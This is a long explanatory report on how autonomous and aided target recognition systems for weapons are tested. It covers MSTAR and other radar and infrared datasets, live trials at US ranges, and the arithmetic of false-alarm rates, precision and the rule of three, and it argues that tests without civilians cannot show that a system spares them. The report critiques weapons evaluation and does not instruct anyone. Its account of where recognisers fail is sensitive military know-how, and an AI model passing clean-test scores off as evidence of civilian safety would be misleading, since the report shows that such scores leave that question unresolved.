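# Testing autonomous targeting systems without civilians, and what the results say about combat

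## Autonomous targeting, clutter and the meaning of a test result

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects in sensor data, such as thermal video or radar images, and classifies them by target type. A person may act on its reports, or a weapon may act on them directly. Developers measure its performance by running it on scenes whose contents they know and counting its right and wrong reports.

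A test result depends heavily on what the test scenes contain. Suppose testers park twenty tanks in an empty field and the software finds nineteen of them, a detection rate of 95%. The same software is then used over a road outside a town, where two tanks are among buses, pickups, a tractor and people walking home. The 95% doesn't measure how often the software will mistake a bus for a tank, since the field had no buses. It may not hold for the tanks either, because one of them is half hidden behind a lorry. The field is a clean scenario, meaning a test scene with military targets and few or no civilians, civilian objects or other distractions, but many of the places where armies fight are more like the road.

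### From sensor data to engagement

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite, and it works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical three-stage design of a radar recogniser to Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, in 1993. In the prescreening stage, the software quickly scans a large image, discards the areas that plainly hold no target and passes on small patches that might hold one. In the discrimination stage, it examines each patch more closely and tries to separate real targets from false alarms caused by natural clutter, such as rocks and trees. In the classification stage, it gives each remaining object a type, and sometimes a model or even an individual identity. The software will often reject a boulder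 before classification, but a bus is metal, runs on wheels and is roughly the size of an armoured vehicle, so the classifier may be the only thing that keeps it out of the target reports.

The vocabulary is not standardised. Older papers used "detection" for prescreening alone, while Zhou and colleagues use it for prescreening and discrimination together. Engineers commonly name the outputs by how specific they are, from detection (something is there) through classification and recognition to identification (it is a T-72 tank). According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on target recognition, each programme has to define these words for itself.

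After a system recognises an object, a person or software must decide to attack it, and a weapon must then engage it, which means firing at it or flying into it. Software can carry out the whole sequence without a person, and whether it does may depend on a setting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the Patriot detects and selects a target but leaves the engagement to the operator, while in "auto-fire" mode it engages the target by itself.

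### Who selects the target

U.S. policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons mainly by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that meets this definition is autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

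A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific" group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a drone into a valley to attack any T-72 it finds has therefore chosen only a kind of target, and the drone is an autonomous weapon because it picks out the individual tank. The U.S. Department of Defense classes homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that maximise the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The seeker still has to find the right object by itself, so the performance of recognisers in traffic also matters for some semi-autonomous weapons.

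The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is, and that international forums have no agreed definition. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously without anyone approving each attack (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, correcting a number of news reports.

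The American wording is under revision. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS would extend the definition to the "kill chain", the linked software and people that lead from a sensor to a strike. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a smaller update.

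Much recognition software never selects a target in the directive's sense. In aided target recognition, the software marks objects and a person decides what to do. *Definitions and Performance Measures* counts most existing recognisers as aided in this broad sense. Decision-support systems are a wider group of tools that give information to the people who plan or order attacks. SIPRI describes autonomous weapons as acting only during a mission. Decision-support software can help staff draw up target lists beforehand and assess damage afterwards. An Israeli system named "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert its operators when a person they have already chosen as a target is at a given place.

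If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Human review is a real safeguard, but SIPRI also describes how people come to rely too much on such systems, until they may do little more than approve what the software recommends.

### Right and wrong reports

To score a recogniser, testers need a record of what was in the scene, called ground truth, and a rule for matching the software's reports to that record. Every object then falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for a hypothetical test with 100 targets and 1,000 other objects.

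| | Software reports a target | Software reports no target |
|---|---|---|
| **Object is a target** | Correct detection: 90 | Miss: 10 |
| **Object is not a target** | False alarm: 50 | Correct rejection: 950 |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system reports as targets, here 90 of 100, or 90%. It means little alone, because software that reported a target at every pixel would reach 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the system reports as targets, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of target reports that are correct, here 90 of 140, or about 64%. It falls as the ratio of non-targets to targets rises, even if the software stays the same. In an empty field, the bottom row of the table has nothing in it.

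Many recognisers give each candidate object a strength score, and engineers set the threshold above which the system reports a candidate. A lower threshold finds more targets but also produces more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic curve, which allows a fairer comparison between two systems than any single number. The curve describes performance on the test images used to produce it, and the same threshold may give quite different results on new data.

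Nobody can say how many non-targets a landscape contains, except in a fixed set of images, so engineers often report false alarms per square kilometre, per image frame or per hour. They also use the term "false-alarm rate" for these figures, which depend heavily on conventions. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that the same rock in a video can produce thirty false alarms in a second, or only one if the testers decide to count it once. Testers also need ground truth, and to verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre they would have to know what every relevant object was across an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which the chapter says is not feasible. They know which vehicles they have parked where inside a military compound, but not which vehicles are on the public road outside it.

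Clutter, in the broad sense, is everything the sensor picks up other than targets, such as terrain, buildings, vegetation and civilian traffic. A confuser is a non-target that looks like a target to the sensor, such as a civilian truck of the same build as an army truck. Specialists often use both words more narrowly. *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines a clutter object as one that resembles a target, and a confuser as an object that testers deliberately place in the experiment to see whether it fools the software.

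The people who write the scoring rules decide how much a confuser lowers the system's score. If a military truck is on the target list, they may count a report of a similar civilian truck as a false alarm or as a correct detection. They can also place the civilian truck in a "don't care" class, where reports don't affect the score, so a recogniser could report every civilian truck on the road without penalty. The result also depends on which answers the software can give. In closed-set recognition, it must assign every object to one of the types it knows, so it labels a bus as whichever military vehicle the bus most resembles. Open-set recognition adds the answer "none of the known types".

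Engineers use the term "operating conditions" for all the factors that might affect a system's performance. These include the state of the target (a turned turret, battle damage), the sensor and its viewing angle, the weather and background, the software's settings, and interactions such as a vehicle standing against a line of trees. Standard operating conditions closely resemble the software's training data, with the same vehicles seen from almost the same angle. Extended operating conditions differ more from that data, perhaps with a steeper view or a different variant of the vehicle. A test under extended conditions can be difficult in all these respects without including any civilians.

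A label such as "high clutter" does not establish how hard a test was, because nobody has found a satisfactory way to measure clutter in an image. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the problem is circular, because an algorithm that could measure clutter would have to tell targets from everything else, which would make it a target recogniser. Two recognisers that rely on different features may also perform poorly on different images, so the same scene can have high clutter for one and low clutter for the other.

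### What a score can stand for

A test is valid when it measures what people claim it measures. A detection rate for tanks measures how well software finds tanks. If a manufacturer offers that figure as proof that a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, it is claiming an ability that the test did not measure, and adding another thousand tanks to the test would not measure it either.

Validity also concerns whether a result carries over to other conditions. Engineers speak loosely of a "probability of detection", but *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls the figure "only a measure of performance in a controlled experiment". It predicts future performance to the extent that future data resemble the test data. SIPRI likewise lists, among the known limits of AI systems, a tendency to fail in environments or tasks they were not designed for. One way this can happen is a background shortcut,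 where a recogniser identifies an object by its surroundings. If it has learned to recognise a field, it will do well on objects in that field but may do badly when the same objects are on a road.

A system's tested conditions are the range of scenes and circumstances that its test results cover. The validity gap is the difference between what a result supports and what people take it to show about real use. Testing in more varied scenes can narrow this gap when the problem is applying results beyond the tested conditions, but if the test measured the wrong thing, only a different measurement can help.

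### Civilian status and the sensor

The gap is a legal concern as well as a technical one. Under the law of war's rule of distinction, attackers may target fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines these categories. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who surrender, or who are too badly wounded to fight, are also protected. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

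A sensor measures shape, heat, reflected radar energy and movement. These are often enough to distinguish military from civilian objects, since few civilians own tanks and most buses are recognizable. But legal status depends on what people are doing and on whose side they are, which may not show in the image. The same pickup can carry a family in the morning and a machine-gun crew in the afternoon. Even among tanks, *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the enemy's T-72 and a NATO member's T-72 as a hard case, because they are the same type of vehicle but only one is a target. The chapter also mentions a programme for telling friend from foe among people on foot, which counted a person as identified once the software had determined that he was carrying a large weapon rather than a length of timber or a farm tool. That is difficult to do well, but it only establishes what the person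 is carrying, and a guard or a farmer with a rifle may be a civilian.

Evidence that a system still recognises its targets in clutter is therefore not evidence that it leaves civilians alone, and each needs its own test. On the road outside the town, one recogniser may find both tanks but also report three buses as targets. Another may miss both tanks because of the traffic and report nothing, so it would not endanger the people on the road but would be useless as a weapon. A third may get a perfect score by correctly reporting a tank while a family is walking past it. Whether an attack on that tank would be lawful also depends on the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The score cannot show whether the attack would meet this rule, because it counts only right and wrong reports and leaves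 out the people next to the target.

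## What past tests and image collections contained

Public test records and image collections only partly support the common criticism that developers have typically tested autonomous targeting systems on military targets alone. Several well-known collections include civilian vehicles, and the largest public collection of radar vehicle images contains no military vehicles. But none of them reproduces a busy street where military vehicles, civilian traffic and pedestrians appear together and the testers know what each object is.

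### Radar images of military vehicles

Lincoln Laboratory built its three-stage radar recogniser for Warbreaker, an American programme to find and destroy mobile targets such as Scud missile launchers. Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, tested it on radar data for 339 targets (tanks, armoured personnel carriers and howitzers) and 5 square kilometres of clutter. The laboratory had clutter images from Stockbridge, New York, and *The Lincoln Laboratory Journal* printed one on its cover that spring. It shows a golf course with a street, a parking lot and the clubhouse.

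Besides military targets, the test included clutter that the software had to reject, including a moderate number of man-made objects. The software's first stage raised about 30 false alarms per square kilometre, the second cut this to 3, and the classifier cut it to 0.3. The system also found every uncamouflaged target, but this means little because the engineers had trained the software on those targets and set its thresholds to get a perfect result on them. The 162 camouflaged targets were a fairer test, and the system found 70% of them.

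The result for man-made objects is based on very few cases. At 3 false alarms per square kilometre, only about 15 objects in the clutter area reached the classifier, and a rate of 0.3 per square kilometre corresponds to one or two objects. According to Novak and colleagues, the classifier mistook 14% of the clutter objects for armoured personnel carriers and none for tanks or howitzers. They processed the targets and the clutter separately, so the test could not show whether the system would find a tank parked among cars.

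Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies on radar recognition still use images from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme of the U.S. Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Keydel, Lee and Moore describe the programme's plan to test algorithms under extended operating conditions that would reflect real battlefields, but the images that became public cover a narrower range of conditions.

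*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes the image collection. The programme flew a radar over vehicles near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 1996. The public release has 17,096 small images, each cut out around a single object. Most of the variety is among the targets. Of the 23 individual objects, 11 are T-72 tanks, some with extra fuel barrels or reactive armour.

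The usual MSTAR test has ten classes. Eight are combat vehicles, from the T-72 to the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, and the other two are a ZIL-131 truck and a D7 bulldozer. In the procedure described in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), researchers train the software on 3,671 images taken by radar at an angle of 17 degrees, then test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Both sets show the same individual vehicles in the same positions on the ground, so the software can learn to recognize the background instead of the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews experiments in which this happened.

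This is a closed-set test, meaning that each of the 3,203 test images shows one of the ten known vehicles. The near-perfect scores that are now routine therefore don't measure how often a system raises false alarms.

The same release can support a harder test. It includes 100 larger clutter scenes, and in 2003 Wise and colleagues ran a prescreener over them and kept about 1,160 patches that looked like targets. More than half of the patches came from man-made things. Isolated objects such as small buildings and vehicles appeared in 345, the edges of roads, fences and the like in 189, and large buildings or parking lots in 122. The researchers also reclassified the truck and the bulldozer from targets to confusers.

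They then arranged the images into ten "missions". The software starts with deliberately little training data, 72 images of one T-72 and 72 patches of easy natural clutter. During a mission it receives one patch at a time, classifies it as target or non-target, and receives the correct answer before the next patch. In the mission named "Confusers", 40% of the 120 images show T-72s, 30% show a truck, a bulldozer or a metal reference object, and 30% show clutter. American military researchers were therefore including trucks that recognisers had to reject more than twenty years ago. However, each patch covers only a few hundred square metres and the software judges it in isolation, so even the hardest mission presents separate objects rather than a whole street.

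### Infrared images

The U.S. Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate filmed a large collection of infrared and ordinary video for developers of recognition software. The targets include people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles, according to the Pentagon's Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), which distributes the collection. It also includes weather data, photographs of the targets and a record of what each video shows.

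Researchers often use only part of a collection. *FDCT* (Sami, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), a study of software that combines infrared and ordinary images, used ten vehicle classes from the Army collection. Eight are military: the T-72 tank, four armoured carriers and scout cars, a self-propelled howitzer, a towed gun and an anti-aircraft vehicle. The other two are a pickup and a "sport vehicle", and there is no class for people.

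This collection is a partial exception to the criticism because it includes a pickup and a sport vehicle. But in this test, mistaking the pickup for an armoured carrier counted the same as confusing two kinds of armoured carrier. The overall accuracy, above 99% for the best system, therefore does not distinguish errors that would endanger civilians from errors that would not. Sami and colleagues did publish a table of which classes the software confused with each other, and it can be used to separate the two kinds of error. They also divided the images between training and testing at random, so almost identical frames of one video could end up in both sets.

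The same study used three smaller collections. One has five types of American military vehicle, a pickup and an "unknown" class. Another has aerial images of cars, vans, tractors, camper vans and other civilian objects. The third shows ships, most of them civilian, from tugboats to passenger vessels. Images of civilian vehicles are therefore available, but it is much harder to find images in which civilian and military vehicles appear together and the correct answer is to leave the civilian ones alone.

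### Radar images of civilian vehicles

The U.S. Air Force has also published radar data on ordinary cars. In *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research*, Dungan, Ash and colleagues describe a collection from 31 circular flights over an area 5 kilometres across. They extracted data for 56 "targets": 33 civilian vehicles, 22 reflectors for calibrating the radar and one open area. Many of the cars are the same model as another in the set, so researchers can train software on one and test it on its match.

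A NATO research group, by contrast, included civilian vehicles specifically as confusers. It put vehicles on a turntable and measured them with a radar on a tower. A turntable is an efficient way to record a vehicle from every side, and it lets researchers compare a tank with a civilian truck under equal conditions, but it removes the surroundings entirely. The group's airborne data show an array of 17 objects, including a T-72 tank and a BMP armoured vehicle, but the array stood on a flat, grassy plain.

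The largest counterexample comes from China's National University of Defense Technology. Liu and colleagues consider MSTAR outdated and, to replace it, assembled 194,324 radar images of 40 types of vehicle between April 2023 and October 2024. All 40 types are civilian cars, buses, trucks or special-purpose vehicles. A drone carried the radar over a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. In the city and factory scenes, buildings and trees partly hide some vehicles or cast radar shadows over them. Recognisers that had done well on older collections did much worse on this one when the scene or viewing angle changed.

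The researchers closely controlled the street scenes in this image collection. They placed the vehicles set distances apart, flew mostly between eight in the evening and two in the morning, and left crowded places such as car parks for a later version. They also left out some vehicles that were too hidden to label. The collection has no military vehicles, so a recogniser can learn from it to tell a minibus from a van but not from an armoured carrier.

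Combining this collection with MSTAR would not solve the problem either. The Chinese images are more than twice as sharp, and the two radars differ in other ways. Software could separate military from civilian vehicles in the combined set by identifying which radar made each image, and a high score achieved that way would not show that it could tell the vehicles apart. Testing for confusion between the two groups requires images of both, taken with the same sensor in the same places.

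### Why testers keep scenes clean

Researchers document some of their reasons for using clean scenes. Other explanations are plausible but rest on inference.

Earlier papers document the need to know the true label of every object. Liu and colleagues identified the vehicles they had brought from ordinary photographs and from records of where they had parked each one, and labelled any other vehicle in the radar images "other". They note that vehicles experimenters don't control are hard to label by type, and that experimenters cannot choose the angle or setting in which these vehicles appear. Wise and colleagues scored whole patches, with a single yes-or-no answer for each, so that they would not have to decide which of several neighbouring objects a report referred to. On a street lined with parked cars, testers would face that decision all the time.

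Researchers also simplify scenes to isolate causes. Liu and colleagues spaced their vehicles apart because they were studying the radar signature of each one by itself. Clean scenes are sensible for this kind of work because, if a recogniser fails on a van standing between a bus and a wall, it is hard to tell which of the three caused the failure.

Cost is another documented obstacle to collecting images. The Chinese team says large and varied radar collections are prohibitively expensive, and blames privacy concerns and the expertise that labelling requires. Its own project took nearly two years, and the cost of flights limited how many angles it could cover. Live tests with crewed civilian traffic would presumably cost more, because testers who want a known label for every moving vehicle have to supply the vehicles, hire the drivers and keep track of both. This is an inference from what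 researchers report about parked vehicles.

Secrecy limits what researchers can share. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2019), in *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR*, offer radar images of model military vehicles, but their university has placed the files under a permanent embargo "due to the nature of data". Another collection, SAMPLE, pairs real radar images of ten military vehicle types with computer-generated ones. Only a portion of it is cleared for public release, according to DSIAC's *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*. These restrictions help explain why so many researchers still use MSTAR, a collection from the 1990s. They don't explain why a scene would lack civilians, since a secret collection can also include civilian vehicles such as buses.

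The technology's origins probably matter more. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an earlier SIPRI study, counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, and most of the 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Recognition software in general could usually identify only large, well-defined military objects, such as tanks, aircraft, submarines and radars. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that the software's weaknesses were not a fundamental problem for many of these systems, because a person made the final decision and the armed forces expected to use the systems where civilians were unlikely to be present.

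That documents the intended use, and it is reasonable to infer that the tests were based on it. A navy that buys a gun to shoot down missiles over the open sea has little reason to test it around civilian vehicles such as buses, and an army that expected columns of Soviet tanks would have tested for tanks. The same weapon or its software may later be used in a different kind of war, with the old test results still on file.

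Boulanin and Verbruggen write that since the 1970s, recognition software had compared sensor data with a stored library of target signatures and reported a match or no match. A developer whose library holds ten vehicles will naturally check whether the software recognises those ten. Buyers may well write their requirements the same way, with a minimum detection rate for each target, though this is a guess. Such a requirement would give a contractor no reason to include anything else.

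Range safety is an obvious reason to keep civilians out of live-fire tests, but it does not explain much else. Testers can represent civilians with empty cars and mannequins, or fly the sensor over a populated scene without a weapon. Safety also does not explain why civilians are missing from the image collections, since collecting images involves no shooting.

### Live tests

In September 2023, the American company Anduril tested its Altius-700M, a loitering munition, at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army range in the Utah desert. The drone carries a 33-pound warhead and can circle for more than an hour before diving into a target. Anduril announced the test in March 2024 and reported "flawless system performance" and direct hits in six missions, in an account carried by ASDNews' *ALTIUS-700M Hits All Targets in Successful Test of Largest Loitering Munition* (2024). Three of the six drones had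 live warheads and three were inert, according to The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target*. The company's video shows one drone hitting a mock-up of an SA-17, a Russian anti-aircraft missile system. Trimble's *Anduril, Army Test Strike and Recon Versions Of Altius-700* describes the test as company-led and the target as a tracked armoured vehicle, which also fits an SA-17 launcher.

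In C4ISRNET's *Anduril attack drone deemed 'accurate and effective' in Dugway trials* (2024), Anduril says the drone was accurate and effective "against the chosen target set", which is a narrower claim than the headline. The six hits show that the drone can fly to a target and strike it, but not whether a person or the software picked out the target, or what the software would have done with a lorry in view. The test was the first to take the drone through the whole sequence from launch to detonation, and a simple scene suited that purpose.

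Spoils of War's *Drone Test*, a sceptical commentary on the demonstration video, opens by mentioning a "black cross on white desert" and remarking that some things never change. The black cross is hard to reconcile with the mock missile launcher in the other accounts, but the underlying point is sound, because a dark object on pale, empty ground is about as easy to pick out as a target can be. The commentary also cites an old scandal in which the Army filled the ammunition compartments of a Bradley armoured vehicle with water so that it would not explode when hit. The scandal is a good reason to examine demonstration videos closely, but it is not evidence that Anduril rigged this one.

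The U.S. Army held its 2020 Project Convergence trial, in which software helped pass targets from sensors to weapons, at Yuma Proving Ground in the Arizona desert. Describing a later experiment there, the Army attributes Yuma's popularity to its clear, stable air, its extremely dry climate and its control over a large part of the radio spectrum. Those conditions make runs easier to compare, but they also spare the equipment the haze and radio interference that are common in war. A successful trial at Yuma can show that sensors, software and weapons exchange information quickly and correctly, but a fast exchange does not show that the object being targeted is a tank.

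An Army trial in 2022 used a setting more like a street. Childers, Millemaci and colleagues (2022), in *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment (IATA) Final Report*, assessed ground robots from three companies at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The robots had to watch an area and detect people, and part of the trial took place among mock buildings on a gravel pad. In one run a pedestrian walked behind a building and reappeared on the other side. In others, two people left a building in different directions or stood behind windows. The fifth and last urban run added a vehicle, and one person got out of it.

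The experimenters told the companies in advance what would happen and let them point and zoom the sensors accordingly. More importantly, the scene included no bystanders. The robots were supposed to detect every person in it, so the runs tested whether they could detect people in a built-up area but not whether they could tell an intruder from a resident. Even so, the trial shows that the Army can put people, buildings and a vehicle into one scene when no weapon is involved.

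The Army has made its testing ranges easier to access. For years it sorted requests into five priority levels, with companies at the lowest, and its top testing officer had to approve their visits personally. Maj. Gen. Patrick Gaydon, who now holds that post, said in The War Zone's 2026 article *Army Scales Back Barriers To Access Its Top Testing Ranges* that about a year earlier he had let testers and local commanders approve visits for work with some connection to defence. In December 2025 the Army also simplified the safety paperwork that troops need before trying prototypes and commercial equipment. One safety release can now cover a group of approved drones, some releases last longer, and the Army waives new evaluations for systems it has already judged low-risk.

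These changes should let more companies test more often, but they do not require anyone to include civilian traffic. Gaydon also wants to cut live testing by 30% and do more of the work with digital models first. Simulations can include civilians at little cost and with no risk of injury, so the shift could make mixed scenes more common if developers choose to include them.

### How common clean testing is

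Published radar research offers the best basis for an estimate. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the studies rely on MSTAR. The usual MSTAR test uses single vehicles on grass, so clean scenes are probably the norm in that field. Many of the alternative datasets also show one type of object at a time, or have only civilian or only military classes, so the remaining studies did not necessarily use mixed scenes. There is no comparable count for infrared work, but the Army collection at least includes civilian vehicles and people.

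The public record therefore includes more than military targets, but testers have rarely made civilians part of the problem the software has to solve. When civilian vehicles appear, they are usually either background that the testers recorded elsewhere or one more class for the software to identify.

People knew early on that this could matter. In the same 1993 issue of The Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Dudgeon and Lacoss pointed out that clutter, including cars and trucks, tends to dominate an image because targets are sparse. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that recognisers worked reliably in good weather against an uncluttered background, but that false detections rose significantly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. They also reported that robotic sentry guns could recognise a human being but could not tell a civilian from a soldier. These findings describe an older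 generation of technology. The 2017 finding on clutter rested on a 2011 technical review, and machine learning for target recognition was still confined to experiments in 2017. The findings are evidence that the weakness was known, but they don't measure what systems can do in 2026.

Much less is public about the tests that armed forces run before they accept a weapon. Academic studies of MSTAR compare algorithms, and an army may require something quite different of a product it intends to buy. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that governments often classified the data used to train and test recognisers, so experts in industry, government and universities could not share it. The MSTAR programme never released all of its target images. Secret tests may include far more civilian traffic than the public ones, or none at all.

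## What a test without civilians can and cannot measure

Testers can estimate the detection rate from a scene that contains only military targets, but they learn nothing about false alarms on civilians. Zhou and colleagues calculate the false-alarm rate by dividing the number of false alarms by the number of non-targets. In this scene both numbers are zero, so the rate is undefined, which readers can easily mistake for a rate of zero.

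Much of the research on MSTAR, the public radar collection from the 1990s, tests software without any non-targets to reject. The collection includes a decoy, but most researchers leave it out. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares recognisers that other researchers had tested on MSTAR. Their average accuracy was 96.5% on the most common ten-class test and 99.1% on an easier one with fewer variants of the vehicles. Readers can often recognise a test without non-targets from its table of results, which lists the true types in rows and the reported types in columns. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the table has an extra row and column for non-targets if the test included any.

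Testers of drone detectors have a similar problem with birds. To find out whether a detector can tell drones from birds, they need birds in the test and a record of where each one flew. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024) describes this as a practical challenge.

Precision is the share of target reports that are correct. In a clean test, every object is a target, so precision is 100% even if the software reports everything it sees. Testers who score whole landscapes may still record false alarms on rocks and bushes, which bring precision below 100% and show how the software handles them.

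### How traffic changes precision

Suppose software with a detection rate of 95% watches an area with 100 military and 10,000 civilian vehicles. It reports 95 of the military vehicles as targets. If its false-alarm rate on civilian vehicles is 1%, it also reports 100 civilian vehicles. Only 95 of its 195 reports are correct, so its precision is 49%, and a weapon that attacked every reported vehicle would attack more civilian vehicles than military ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the software reports only 10 civilian vehicles, and its precision is 95 out of 105, or 90%. A test without civilian vehicles would not show the difference between these two systems, because both detect 95 of the 100 military vehicles.

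The general formula uses the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate per civilian vehicle f, and the number r of civilian vehicles for each military one:

precision = d / (d + f × r)

The table keeps the detection rate at 95% and varies the traffic.

| Civilian vehicles per military vehicle | Precision at a 1% false-alarm rate | Precision at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
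| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 49% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 49% |

Ten times as much traffic lowers precision as much as ten times as many mistakes per vehicle. The proportion of non-targets therefore also affects precision in tests that include them, and testers rarely use realistic proportions. In the "Confusers" mission of the AdaptSAPS radar problem set, 40% of the images show targets, or 1.5 non-targets per target. Software with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 98% there. If nothing else changes, the two rates stay the same in a busier place, but users have to recalculate precision for the traffic they expect.

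Precision is also a poor measure of how many civilians are in danger. If the area in the example had 1,000 military vehicles instead of 100, precision at the 1% false-alarm rate would rise from 49% to 90%, but the software would still wrongly report 100 civilian vehicles as military. The number of these errors depends only on the false-alarm rate and the number of civilian vehicles.

Readers need to know which formula a published "false-alarm rate" uses. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found several incompatible formulas under that name in research on detecting computer attacks. One of them, which the drone-detector test method also uses, divides false reports by all reports. The software in the first example has a false-alarm rate of 51% by that formula, because 100 of its 195 reports are false, but 1% by the formula Zhou and colleagues use.

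### How many civilian vehicles a test needs

Testers need a large number of civilian vehicles to show that a false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the software has a probability p of wrongly reporting any one civilian vehicle, and testers show it n vehicles that they have picked independently. The probability that it makes no mistake at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does make none, testers who want 95% confidence can rule out every value of p that would have given such a perfect run a probability below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

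(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If the software makes no mistakes on n civilian vehicles, testers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate, p, is below about 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, comes from setting the chance of no mistakes, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, testers need 299 civilian vehicles without a mistake, and for 0.1% they need 2,995. If the software makes one mistake, the requirement for 1% rises to more than 470 vehicles.

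The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A complication that has not happened in a series of patients may still happen to the next patient.

A field trial might include twenty civilian cars. If the software ignores all of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, which would mean 1,400 wrongly reported vehicles among the 10,000 in the example. A clean test has no civilian vehicles (n = 0), so the probability of a run without false alarms is 1 whatever the false-alarm rate p. The test therefore can't rule out any false-alarm rate, even 100%.

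These limits are worst cases, and the true rate may be far lower. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has a useful rule for reporting them. Evaluators fix the highest acceptable rate before the test and call a claim "supported" only if the upper limit of the result is no higher than that rate. *R-BED* describes the alternative, "unresolved", as "not synonymous with safe". A claim is unresolved if the upper limit is higher or important evidence is missing, and a claim about civilians remains unresolved after a clean test.

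A test with no failures is stronger evidence about common mistakes than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked this out for safety tests of AI models, and the same arithmetic applies to vehicles. If 520 cases produce no failures, the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. A moderate-sized test with civilians can therefore expose or largely rule out gross errors, even if it is too small to establish a very low failure rate.

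Running enough tests is harder when the safeguard is a person who checks the software's reports. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (2024), Helmer, Boardman and colleagues point out that most AI needs many test cases, but people can run only a few. They know of no demonstrated way to make up for the shortage. If an operator and the software together handle 30 cases without a mistake, their combined error rate could still be nearly 10%.

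Small samples also make detection rates uncertain. If software finds 19 of 20 tanks, the measured rate is 95%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%.

### Repeated passes and independent trials

The rule of three applies only to independent trials, and repeated passes over the same few vehicles are not independent. Suppose testers hire ten civilian vehicles and record each of them 300 times from the air. If the software makes no mistake on any of the 3,000 images, they might claim a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. But one in ten civilian vehicles may have a shape that the software mistakes for a military vehicle on every pass. The probability that ten randomly chosen vehicles include none with such a shape is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%. The software could therefore score perfectly on all 3,000 images and still report a tenth of civilian vehicles as military. More passes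 over the same vehicles can show how results vary with angle and light, but they cannot reveal errors on vehicle shapes missing from the test.

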